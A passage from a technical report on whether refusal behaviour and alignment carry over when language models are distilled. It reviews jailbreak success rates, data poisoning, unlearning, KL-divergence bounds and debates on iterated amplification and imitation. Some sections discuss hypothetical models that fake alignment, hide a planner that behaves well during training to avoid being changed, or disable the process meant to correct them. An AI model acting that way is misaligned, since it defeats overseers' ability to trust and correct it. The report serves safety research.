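Shang and colleagues also used SafeLM to teach two larger Llama models. Llama splits text into different tokens than SafeLM does, which makes their predictions harder to compare. For example, "ammonium" is one token in SafeLM but two in Llama, "ammon" and "ium". Shang and colleagues used GOLD, which groups tokens so that each group covers the same text in both models, then compares the groups. A simpler method that paired tokens by position gave the 3-billion-parameter student an ASR of 23.6% after math training, which was worse than no distillation (18.7%).

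| Student | Rise in ASR without distillation | Rise with on-policy distillation | Share of the rise avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, 1.7 billion parameters | 11.6 points | 5.0 points | 57% |
| Llama, 3 billion | 18.2 points | 9.9 points | 46% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 16.2 points | 11.4 points | 29% |

*Effect of math training on students with and without distillation from SafeLM.*

The benefit for the largest student is less certain than the table suggests. After math training, its average ASR was 11.9% with distillation and 16.7% without. Nearly all of the difference comes from one of the four tests, where the ASR was 10% instead of 28%. The percentages on that test are all multiples of 2%, which suggests it has only 50 requests. On another test, the distilled student did slightly worse (18% against 15%).

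The chat and safety examples contributed to the result too. When Shang and colleagues left them out for the 3-billion-parameter student, its ASR rose by 13.5 points instead of 9.9, and its general abilities also declined.

The distilled student's advantage disappeared when the later training included enough harmful data. Shang and colleagues replaced part of the math data with harmful questions and answers, then tested the 1.7-billion-parameter students on similar questions. With pure math data, the ASR was 21.4% for the distilled student and 38.4% for the student without distillation. With 10% harmful data, the rates were closer, at 51.0% and 57.4%, and with 20% or more they were about equal. SafeLM's ASR was still only 23.2% with 20% harmful data, so the distilled student had inherited only part of SafeLM's robustness.

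Shang and colleagues also distilled SafeLM, a text-only model, into a vision-language model that had already had safety training. After further training on science questions, the student's ASR on harmful image prompts was 8.8%, compared with 33.3% without distillation. But SafeLM was the only safety-pretrained teacher in the refusal experiments, and the method needs prompts from the teacher's safety pretraining data, which outside developers often won't have.

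### Safe answers that made students less safe

Training directly on a safe teacher's answers to dangerous requests should pass on refusals more reliably. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three smaller models to reproduce the answers of OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages. They tested the models on 3,150 harmful prompts from a different collection, also in ten languages, four of which had appeared in training. GPT-4o judged whether the answers were unsafe.

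| Model | Unsafe answers before distillation | Unsafe answers after distillation |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (teacher) | 3.1% | – |
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% |

Llama's increase could be due to chance, but Gemma's and Qwen's persisted across repeated runs. The failure is notable because the training data consisted entirely of the kind of request distillation usually leaves out.

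Zhang, Liu and colleagues partly blame the teacher's more nuanced answers. Another model classified 57% of o1-mini's answers as simple refusals and 33% as "boundary" cases, which discuss a sensitive subject, such as a controversial historical event, while avoiding anything harmful. A student that copies such answers may learn to engage with dangerous requests without learning where the teacher stops. When the researchers removed the boundary cases, the damage shrank or reversed, and the rate of unsafe answers fell for two of the models.

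The students' accuracy on GSM8K, a math benchmark, also fell by 4.6 to 7.8 percentage points, and it remained lower even without the boundary cases. Some of the lost safety may therefore be part of a general loss of earlier training, which Piskorz and colleagues found to depend heavily on the learning rate. All three students refused most harmful requests before distillation, so distillation could have weakened refusal behavior they already had.

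Students can also lose these habits when they learn from harmless data. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* distilled three models into smaller models from the same families, using 15,000 ordinary instructions. It trained one group of students on the instructions in the models' usual chat format and another on the same text without the chat markers, then tested all of them on harmful requests in the chat format.

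| Student and test | ASR before | After training without chat markers | After training in chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, HarmBench | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% |
| Gemma, SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% |
| Qwen, HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% |

The chat markers are part of the state, so students trained without them learned in states further from the test states. This may be why they kept more of their refusals. They also improved less at following instructions.

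The largest safety losses occurred when both the teacher and the student used the chat format. Giving it to only one of them did little harm. When only the student had it, Llama's ASR on HarmBench was 13.4% and Gemma's on SORRY-Bench was 18.3%. The paper concludes from the teacher-only result that the student's format matters most, but this does not explain why the losses were largest when both models used the chat format. The teacher did not cause every large loss, since Gemma's ASR on SORRY-Bench reached 53.2% after training on the same data in chat format without a teacher.

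### Copying the reasons for a refusal

A student might generalize better if it learned why to refuse. In *deliberative alignment*, a reasoning model reads a harmful request and the relevant safety policy, then writes its reasoning and an answer. Another model removes bad examples, and the student trains on the remaining reasoning and answers without seeing the policy.

Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, tested whether safety behavior survives distillation, using seven teachers and six students. Larger teachers gave safer answers to the training prompts but did not reliably produce safer students. A small teacher could also badly damage a larger student's general abilities, as when a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model lost about half of its performance on general tests after learning from a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher.

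Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight answers to each harmful request. Many of the requests that had led to an unsafe answer got a safe one more than half the time. The students had learned to refuse these requests, but not consistently. Testing each request only once can therefore miss a dangerous answer that the student would give one time in four.

Pathmanathan and Huang attribute the unsafe answers to the model each student was before distillation. The student's token probabilities were closer to the earlier model's on unsafe answers than on safe ones. We would expect this if some states still lead to the old behavior, but it doesn't prove that they do. Distillation mainly taught these students to reason about safety and refuse, so an answer that does neither would look more like the earlier model's, whatever caused it.

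Pathmanathan and Huang still made practical use of the difference by generating eight answers and choosing the one whose internal representation was least like the earlier model's. This lowered the ASR by an average of 28% to 35% on three tests, and a similar benefit remained after reinforcement learning. They describe the loss of general abilities as minimal, but the average scores they report fell by 7.6% on math and 11.4% on general knowledge.

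### Repairing safety on the student's own text

Several methods from 2026 use on-policy distillation to add or restore refusals. In many of them, the teacher is the same model as the student, but with added instructions to refuse harmful requests. The student answers without these instructions, and the teacher scores each token of the answer with them in its context. This requires no separate safe model, but the student can't become much safer than it already is when given the instructions.

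In *EOPSA*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how far into an unsafe answer such a teacher remains useful. They let the student begin an answer, had the teacher finish it, and counted how often the result was safe. This *teacher rescue rate* fell steeply as the student's part got longer, much as in Li and colleagues' experiment with long math answers. Evidently, a teacher that reliably refuses at the first word can lose this ability partway through a harmful answer that another model began.

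Very short rollouts also have a drawback. When Liu and colleagues reversed the roles and had the student finish safe answers that the teacher had begun, longer beginnings led to safer results. Their method therefore trains on the longest rollouts for which the rescue rate stays above a set threshold, and lengthens them as the student improves.

Most of the teacher's corrections also had little to do with safety. About 8% of tokens accounted for 80% of the total KL divergence, and 71% of those tokens reflected differences in style, grammar or wording, caused largely by the teacher's extra instructions. Liu and colleagues kept only the roughly 2% of all tokens where the teacher would turn toward refusal or caution, for instance by writing "But" where the student would write "The". They report that training on these tokens made students safer than full distillation did, preserved more of their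 reasoning ability, and took about half the computation for rollouts.

*SafeSteer* (2026) gives another example of selective transfer. Its teacher was a version of the student with a steering vector that pushed it toward refusal, so strongly that it refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions. The student learned to refuse harmful requests but not harmless ones. The method applies the teacher's scores only at tokens that matter for safety, which may be why the student did not copy the teacher's excessive caution.

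In *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety*, Guo, Ma and colleagues (2026) repair models after an attacker has added harmful examples to their training data. They use two teachers. The original model supplies the target probabilities for harmful prompts, and the corrupted model supplies them for the customer's task, such as writing database queries. In one test, the harmful examples had raised a Llama-2 model's attack success rate from 1.7% to 62.1%. The repair lowered it to 2.4%, and the model still wrote database queries as well as before.

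That result depended on the prompt format. When Guo and colleagues repaired and tested the same model with a plain format that the attacker had not used, its attack success rate was 28.3%. The original model, which served as the teacher, was also less safe in this format, with a rate of 18.6%, so it had less safe behavior to transfer.

Despite the paper's title, the training procedure it describes uses stored prompts and responses and never has the student write text, so it is off-policy distillation in this report's terminology. The student still recovered, as Askin and colleagues' realigned students did.

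### Abilities that never reach the student

Distillation can also leave out abilities that developers don't want the student to have. *Unlearning* methods try to remove a dangerous ability, such as knowledge of biological weapons, from a model. They usually only suppress it, and a little further training brings it back.

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first tested whether a model would lose an ability by perfectly imitating another model that lacked it. They trained a small model on English and Korean text and a second model, the teacher, on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the teacher's predictions on both languages until the two models' predictions were nearly identical. They also trained a third model, starting from random parameters, to match the same teacher.

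The outputs of all three models showed equally little ability in Korean. Lee and colleagues then trained each model on Korean text. The model that had previously learned Korean relearned it quickly, while the other two learned it slowly and at about the same rate. Experiments with arithmetic, where the ability to remove was multiplication and division, gave the same result. A student that matches a safe model's outputs on every available test may therefore still respond differently to further training.

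Developers rarely have a teacher that never learned the dangerous ability. Lee and colleagues found that a teacher whose ability has been suppressed can often serve instead. They applied standard unlearning methods to the bilingual model and distilled the result into a randomly initialized model. The student learned the behavior the teacher still showed, but was much slower than the teacher to relearn Korean. In some cases, it was almost as slow as a model that had never seen Korean.

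Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it through distillation. The damaged model starts from

$$\theta_{\text{start}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}+\alpha\beta N$$

where N is random noise, β is its scale and α sets the amount of damage. With α = 0, nothing changes, and with α = β = 1, the student starts from random parameters. More damage made relearning slower but repair more expensive. At the strongest setting, the model resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, for 60–80% of the computation.

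The results were weaker on a more realistic test, which used Gemma-2-2B and knowledge related to biological and cyber weapons. The method slowed relearning, but general knowledge fell by an average of 4.9%, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they repaired the model with too little data, equal to only 0.015% of its pretraining text.

Shang and colleagues tried to remove biological knowledge from a student without first damaging its parameters. The teacher had never seen the hazardous material, but the student had. Math training after on-policy distillation raised the student's score on questions about hazardous biology only from 31.3% to 32.0%, compared with a rise from 28.1% to 36.3% for a conventionally unlearned version. However, the math problems contained no biology, whereas Lee and colleagues trained their models directly on the subject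 they had removed. Lee and colleagues' results suggest that Shang and colleagues' student would relearn biology quickly if trained on it, because the student started from parameters that already held the knowledge.

### From missing abilities to alignment

When Lee and colleagues presented their paper on an online forum in June 2025, a reader asked whether distilling an aligned model would produce an aligned student. One author replied that the results weakly suggest it would for behavior such as refusing harmful requests and resisting jailbreaks, and that this behavior might even become more robust. The author was much less sure about hidden properties, such as whether a model is scheming or has a misaligned goal, and worried that misalignment could emerge in later training.

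*Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, a later personal essay by one of the paper's authors, is more hopeful. It speculates that if a model only pretends to be aligned, a student with fresh parameters would learn "what the teacher is pretending to be", because the teacher's outputs show only safe behavior and the student has no hidden structure from which to recover what the teacher conceals.

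This argument has two problems. First, the essay relies on the early finding that hidden traits pass only between models with the same starting parameters, but *Imprinting* and Tang et al. have since reported exceptions. Second, the student must also behave well in states where the teacher's pretense never came up, and the teacher's outputs don't determine what the student does there.

The analogy with unlearning is also weak for refusals. A student will not learn Korean if nothing in its training teaches it. But a student whose own pretraining included text about explosives has to learn to refuse to explain them, because it will not refuse merely for lack of training in explaining them.

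### Models distilled without permission

Anthropic states in its post about the secret copying of Claude that illicitly distilled models "lack necessary safeguards", and a few lines later that they are "unlikely to retain" them. The post reports no safety tests of models from DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax, the three companies Anthropic accuses, so its claim about safeguards is a prediction. Some safeguards, such as filters that screen users' requests, are separate from the model, so training on its answers could not transfer them.

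According to Anthropic, DeepSeek also used some of the exchanges to have Claude grade answers against rubrics, so that Claude's grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. A student trained this way writes its own answers instead of copying Claude's, and how much safety it learns depends partly on what the rubrics reward.

A low refusal rate in one of these companies' models would not show how the copied data affected refusals either. The company might have done little safety training of its own, or it might have added enough to hide the data's effect. To isolate that effect, somebody would have to train the same starting model with and without the copied answers and compare the results.

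Jahan and Sun (2025) made a small comparison of this kind in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*. They trained a Llama-3 model on answers from Meditron-7B, a medical model, and included no safety examples. On 50 harmful medical prompts, the Llama model gave 23 unsafe answers before this training and 43 after it. Meditron itself gave 33, so it had little safety behavior to pass on. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a student can lose its own safety behavior than that it can fail to inherit a careful teacher's.

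Zhang, Liu and colleagues' experiment with o1-mini is closer to the case of a carefully tested commercial model, because they, like a company copying such a model, had access only to its answers. But they used answers to harmful prompts, and a company that copies mainly code and tool use would collect few of those. Its student model would probably have to rely on refusals learned before distillation. In the experiments with harmless instructions, the student's ASR after distillation ranged from almost unchanged to more than three times as high.

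## What tests of the teacher show about the student

Even excellent test results for a teacher are surprisingly weak evidence about its student. A developer who distills an overseen model already has the teacher's results, and could skip a lot of expensive work if they also applied to the student.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose testers examine 3,000 of the teacher's rollouts and find no harmful act. If a fraction p of all its rollouts are harmful, the chance of finding none in 3,000 is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5% for p = 0.001. The testers can therefore be 95% confident that the teacher's harm rate is below about 0.1%, but not that it is much lower. At a rate of 0.1%, a model that handles a million requests a day would act harmfully about 1,000 times a day.

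If testers see no harm in any rollout, the 95% upper limit on the rate of harm is roughly 3 divided by the number of rollouts. A limit of 1 in 10,000 therefore takes 30,000 harmless rollouts, and 1 in a million takes 3 million. The calculation assumes that testers recognize harm when they see it and that their prompts are a random sample of the ones users will send.

### From the teacher's harm rate to the student's

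If the student's rollouts are distributed almost like the teacher's, its harm rate can't be much higher than the teacher's. By the *data-processing inequality*, grouping outcomes into coarser categories never increases the KL divergence between two distributions. So if we sort rollouts into harmful and harmless, the divergence between the student's split and the teacher's is at most the divergence between their full rollout distributions.

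Write P_T and P_S for the teacher's and student's distributions over complete rollouts, and p and q for their harm rates. Then

$$\text{forward:}\quad \mathrm{KL}(P_T\,\|\,P_S)\ \ge\ p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

$$\text{reverse:}\quad \mathrm{KL}(P_S\,\|\,P_T)\ \ge\ q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

A developer who knows p and an upper limit on the left side can solve for the largest possible q. If a teacher does harm in 1 of 10,000 rollouts and the total KL is at most 0.02, the student's harm rate can reach about 2% when the limit applies to the forward KL, but only about 0.6% when it applies to the reverse KL. For the forward KL, q = 0.0204 makes the right side −0.0005 + 0.0205 = 0.02. For the reverse KL, q = 0.0063 makes it 0.0261 − 0.0062, or about 0.02.

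The forward limit is looser because forward KL averages over the teacher's rollouts, nearly all of which are harmless. A student that does harm 2% of the time makes harmless rollouts about 2% less likely, which raises the forward KL by −ln(0.98), or about 0.02. How the student distributes that 2% among harmful rollouts hardly affects the forward KL. Reverse KL averages over the student's own rollouts, and each harmful one contributes a term of ln(q/p), which is about 4.1 here.

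| Teacher's harm rate | Student's limit, forward KL of 0.02 | Student's limit, reverse KL of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.0% | 0.6% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2.0% | 0.3% |
| 0 | 2.0% | 0 |

With forward KL, a safer teacher barely lowers the limit. With reverse KL, making the teacher 100 times safer, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million, only halves the limit. The last row is hypothetical for language models because they give every token some probability.

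These limits are worst cases. A student reaches them only if it differs from the teacher solely in how often it does harm, and a real student would probably differ mostly in harmless wording. But the developer can't tell from the KL figure alone which kind of difference it measures.

The first row of the table is for a teacher with 3,000 clean rollouts. Even with a KL of 0.02, the developer could conclude only that the student's harm rate is at most 1.2% or 2.4%. Testing 3,000 of the student's own rollouts and finding no harm would lower the limit to 0.1% and would not require measuring the KL.

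### How close is close enough

The KL over a complete rollout is the sum of the expected KLs at each token. Forward KL takes these expectations over the teacher's text, and reverse KL takes them over the student's. For a 1,000-token answer, a total KL of 0.02 averages 0.00002 per token. If the teacher gives each of two tokens a 50% chance, a student with that per-token KL would give them 50.3% and 49.7%.

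A student that gave them 57% and 43% would have a KL of about 0.01, which would still look like close agreement, but over 1,000 tokens this adds up to 10. With a forward KL of 10, the student's harm rate could be as high as 99.995%. With a reverse KL of 10, it could be 100%, because a student that always does harm can have a reverse KL as low as ln(10,000), or 9.2. A student much smaller than its teacher is unlikely to match it closely enough for either bound to be useful.

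Some training losses don't correspond to either bound. The basic on-policy loss of Agarwal and colleagues, for example, uses per-token forward KL on the student's own text, which doesn't add up to a KL between the two models' distributions over rollouts.

### When the prompts change

Like the log-loss guarantee for behavior cloning, both bounds average over prompts. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 asks for something dangerous and the teacher complies with a tenth of these requests, so its overall harm rate is again 1 in 10,000. A student that complies with 99.9% of them but otherwise matches the teacher perfectly has a forward KL of 0.006 and a reverse KL of 0.002, both well below 0.02. If somebody sends this student only dangerous requests, its harm rate is 99.9%.

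The KL that the developer measured gives no bound for a kind of prompt that was absent from the measurement. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* makes the same point about training a model to be acceptable on average.

### Further training on top of a copy

Developers often train a model further with reinforcement learning and penalize it for moving too far from the model they started with. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that when the starting model is a copy of a trusted teacher, staying close to the copy need not mean staying close to the teacher.

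KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality, so a model can have a small divergence from the student, and the student a small one from the teacher, while the model's divergence from the teacher is huge. Suppose the teacher never does harm, and the student does harm in 1% of rollouts but otherwise matches the teacher. The forward KL from teacher to student is only 0.01. A third model that starts as an exact copy of the student has a KL of zero from it, but an infinite KL from the teacher, because it sometimes does harm and the teacher never does. If reinforcement learning then trains this model with a KL penalty toward the student, the penalty does little to stop harm from becoming more common. A model that does harm in every rollout can have a KL of only ln(100), or 4.6, from the student.

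The paper's main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that assigns probability to every computable explanation of a person's behavior, with more for simpler ones. When something unprecedented happens, the imitator gives some probability to the person starting to do something new. "From now on, maximize reward" is a short description, so it gets some probability even if the person would never behave that way. If the description adds 20 bits to an explanation, that probability is at least about 2⁻²⁰, and a model that follows it from then on accumulates a total KL divergence from the imitator of at most about 14 nats.

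This limit doesn't depend on how safe the person was. More training data helps extremely slowly, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. According to the paper, limiting total variation distance, another common measure of difference, would be even worse and would fail even if the imitator were perfect.

Real networks only approximate such an imitator. But Cohen, Bengio and colleagues also trained a language model with reinforcement learning and a penalty for departing from Mixtral-8x7B. Mixtral rarely gave simple behaviors a very low probability, and the trained model exploited this. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic.

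### Iterated distillation and amplification

Some proposals for controlling very capable AI depend on many rounds of copying. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, designed *iterated distillation and amplification* (IDA) to produce a system that is more capable than any person but still does what its overseer wants. For a personal assistant, it would work like this:

1. A person trains a model to imitate how they would do the job.
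2. The person then works with many copies of the model. One might schedule meetings while another manages the budget. This is *amplification*, and the group should make better decisions than the person alone, though slowly and at high cost.
3. A new model learns to reproduce the group's decisions quickly. This is *distillation*.
4. The person works with copies of the new model, and the cycle repeats.

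The game-playing program AlphaGo Zero improved in a similar way. A slow search through possible moves found better moves than its network did alone, and the network then learned to predict the result of the search.

Each distillation in IDA has to preserve alignment, because each model, along with any faults it has, becomes part of the group that trains the next. Under the reverse KL bound, if each round allows a reverse KL of 0.02, a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 can grow to 0.6% after one round, 2.8% after two and 6.6% after three. This calculation leaves out amplification, which could filter out harmful suggestions or multiply them.

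A guarantee about average behavior is also not enough for a very capable system, because one rare failure could be irreversible, for instance if the model disabled the process meant to correct it. Christiano's *Prize for probable problems*, a list of ways the scheme could fail, includes the possibility that no method can satisfy safety properties in the worst case.

His main reply is that the student doesn't have to copy its teacher perfectly. It may make ordinary mistakes as long as it never works against its overseer, and a developer can leave a wide safety margin around that failure. The amplified group should also be more capable than the model it is training, which helps it look for dangerous behavior. It can search for inputs that cause failures and train on them, try to prove that no such inputs exist, or study the model's internal workings.

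*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, a 2022 paper, tried the first of these on a small scale. Its task was to keep a model from writing stories in which people get injured. People used a software tool to help them search for injuries that a filter had missed. The researchers then trained the filter on what the search found, but a search can always miss something.

Christiano argues that the searcher needs to be reliable only on average. If it fails 10% of the time, that means 10% of searches miss a problem, which is very different from the model being dangerous in 10% of cases. If the failures were independent, five searches would all miss a problem only once in 100,000 times. But a searcher with a blind spot for a particular problem would miss it in all five.

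### How exact a copy has to be

In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), Eliezer Yudkowsky accepts that a perfect copy of a trustworthy person would be trustworthy, but asks how quickly this stops being true as the copy becomes less exact. He thinks the answer depends on the kind of error. A copy that is only slightly less intelligent than the original would probably still be safe, while one that is merely good enough to fool human judges could have any fault that people can't detect.

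His example is a program that solves a Rubik's Cube but also makes the computer's memory emit cellphone signals. A developer can easily check that the program solves the puzzle, but it is much harder to check that it does nothing else.

The KL bounds partly answer Yudkowsky's question. A small reverse KL over complete rollouts limits hidden faults, including ones that nobody can recognize, because the inequality holds for any set of rollouts. But the KL has to be very small, and the bound holds only for the prompts on which the developer measured the KL.

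Yudkowsky also argues that imitating someone exactly is harder than doing their job well. For example, it is harder to build a Go program that experts can't tell apart from a particular historical master than to build one that beats him. A system that could imitate people almost perfectly might therefore be dangerous before anyone could use it to make AI safe.

Christiano agrees that the scheme can't rely on perfect imitation. He expects imperfect copies to "mess up all over the place", and wants to arrange training so that a less capable copy is no less aligned. He admits that this depends on solving two other problems, understanding what the model is doing and preventing rare disasters, and that he would largely give up on the approach if either proved impossible. His scheme therefore needs new checks on the student in every round, rather than trusting it because its teacher was safe.

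### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, propose a student that notices when its training data don't settle what the teacher would do. At each step, it does the following:

1. It keeps a list of possible models of the teacher, each weighted by how well it predicted the teacher's past actions.
2. It ranks them by weight and keeps the plausible ones. A model is plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all models ranked above it.
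3. It gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model assigns to it.
4. These probabilities may add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, it asks the teacher to choose the action.

Suppose students A and B from the car example are the two plausible models of the teacher. On the road, both hold the wheel steady with probability 0.99 and turn it with probability 0.01. The lower of the two models' probabilities for each action add up to 1, so the imitator never asks the teacher for help. On the verge, A steers back with probability 0.99, while B does so with probability 0.01 and otherwise holds the wheel steady. The lower probability for each action is 0.01, and these add up to 0.02, so the imitator asks for help 98% of the time.

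DAgger, by contrast, usually queries the teacher only after the student has acted. It also relies on restarting the task many times, whereas Cohen, Hutter and Nanda allow an environment that never resets.

Their guarantee has several parts. Let w be the weight that the imitator initially gives to the correct model of the teacher. With probability at least 1 − α/w, the correct model always stays on the plausible list. If θ_t is the probability of asking for help at step t and there are |𝒜| possible actions, then

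$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\theta_t^{\,3}\Big]\ \le\ \frac{|\mathcal{A}|}{\alpha^{3}}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right)$$

The sum is finite, so the imitator asks for help less often over time. If the correct model stays on the list, events that would be extremely unlikely with the teacher in control stay unlikely with the imitator in control. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also bound the reverse KL between the teacher and the imitator, which limits harm more tightly than the forward KL.

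One test of the idea used a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. The imitator considered about half a million models of the agent. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client quit.

The theoretical guarantee is far weaker than this result. If all the models started with equal weight, the formula limits the travel agent's sum to about 2 × 10⁵⁰, although a sum over 32,768 steps can't exceed 32,768 anyway. The bound on harmful events is also very loose. For a task with two actions and 1,000 steps, a correct model with an initial weight of 10%, and α = 0.001, it falls below 100% only for events whose probability under the teacher is less than about 1 in 10³⁴⁵⁰⁰⁰, so in practice it protects only against things the teacher would never do.

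The correct model of the teacher also has to be on the list from the start, which is unrealistic for a human teacher. Developers have to choose α without knowing w, and keeping track of every plausible model would take far too much computation for a large network. The robots that ask for help when several networks disagree use a version of the same idea that needs less computation, but it lacks the guarantee, since a robot won't ask if all its networks share a mistake.

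Cohen, Bengio and colleagues suggest using such an imitator as the starting model for reinforcement learning. It would assign zero probability to any action that even one plausible model of the teacher rules out, so the penalty for departing from the starting model would outweigh any reward for that action. They have not tested this because no tractable version of the imitator exists yet.

### Is pure imitation safe?

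Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that even a very advanced system trained only to imitate people would be unlikely to cause human extinction. No person has ever taken control of all humanity, and very few people would let everyone die if they did. A system that did both would be an extremely poor imitation of a human, so training should strongly discourage such behavior.

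Cohen and Hutter respond to six arguments for the opposite conclusion. David Krueger argues in one of them that "achieve the goal in the best possible way" may be a simpler rule than "achieve it as a person would", and that an imitator might learn the simpler rule from examples in which both lead to the same action. They reply that the imitator's rule has to fit all its data, and that a rule under which people act like people in most situations and like perfect planners in a few would be more complicated than one under which they always act like people.

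Another argument is that the network might contain a hidden planner with its own goals. The planner would imitate people during training to avoid being changed, then pursue its goals once people used the system. Cohen and Hutter answer that such a planner would contribute nothing during training except approving the output of the part that predicts human behavior, so training should put its parameters to better use. They acknowledge that this argument depends on the network's architecture and is not conclusive.

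Their case is strongest for situations like those in the training data. In other situations, the data may not distinguish a good imitation from a bad one, just as they didn't distinguish A from B. In those same situations, Cohen, Bengio, Hutter and colleagues expect an ideal imitator to give some probability to actions a person would never take. The two papers are compatible, because an imitator that gives a disastrous action a tiny probability will rarely take it unless later training rewards it.

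The argument also covers only the imitation of people. A derived model imitates another model, and the experiments on subliminal learning show that a student can pick up a misaligned teacher's traits from data that look harmless.

### Is pure imitation enough?

Critics argue that pure imitation is too limited to be useful. People learn new subjects over months and years, and a model trained on records of what they did may copy their current skills but not their ability to keep learning.

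One possible test is to stop AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, at grandmaster level (an Elo rating of about 2,500) and train another network on the record of its improvement up to that point. The critics are confident that this network could not keep improving to a rating of 3,500 by imitation alone, with no further training. Defenders reply that it could if it had a chess simulator and as many practice games as AlphaZero, and that a sufficiently faithful imitation of a person would also learn as that person does.

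Nobody seems to have run this test, and developers have mostly avoided the question by combining imitation with other kinds of learning. Critics point out that the safety argument for imitation then no longer applies. A program that learned Pac-Man from players who spared the ghosts would soon stop sparing them if it were then trained to maximize its score. Cohen and Hutter largely agree. They consider reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term far more dangerous than imitators, and recommend that regulators treat the two differently. Current language models are trained with both imitation and reinforcement learning, so an argument about pure imitation can't establish that they are safe.

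### Testing the student directly

To find out whether alignment survived distillation, a developer therefore has to test the student. Four kinds of test follow from the analysis above. The developer should also run each one on the teacher and on the student before distillation, to separate behavior the student failed to learn from behavior it lost.

1. *The student's own rollouts.* Let the student write complete answers and report its harm rate separately for ordinary prompts and for each kind of dangerous request. To get the 95% limit down to 0.1% for each kind, testers need 3,000 clean rollouts of that kind.

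2. *Long tasks.* A clean record on 3,000 single decisions is compatible with a harm rate of 0.1% per decision. If the decisions were independent, an agent with that rate would have a 63% chance of doing something harmful in a task with 1,000 of them. Testers should therefore count whole tasks, preferably in a simulation where the agent can delete files or send messages without real consequences.

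3. *Corrupted prefixes.* Start the student partway through a harmful answer, after its own earlier mistake, or after a misleading tool output. Then let the teacher continue from the same points. If only the teacher recovers, distillation failed to pass on that behavior. If neither does, the teacher was probably unable to teach it.

4. *Further fine-tuning.* Train copies of the student on harmless data of the kind customers might use, then repeat the other tests. Shang and colleagues' two distilled students looked equally safe until math training revealed a threefold difference between them.
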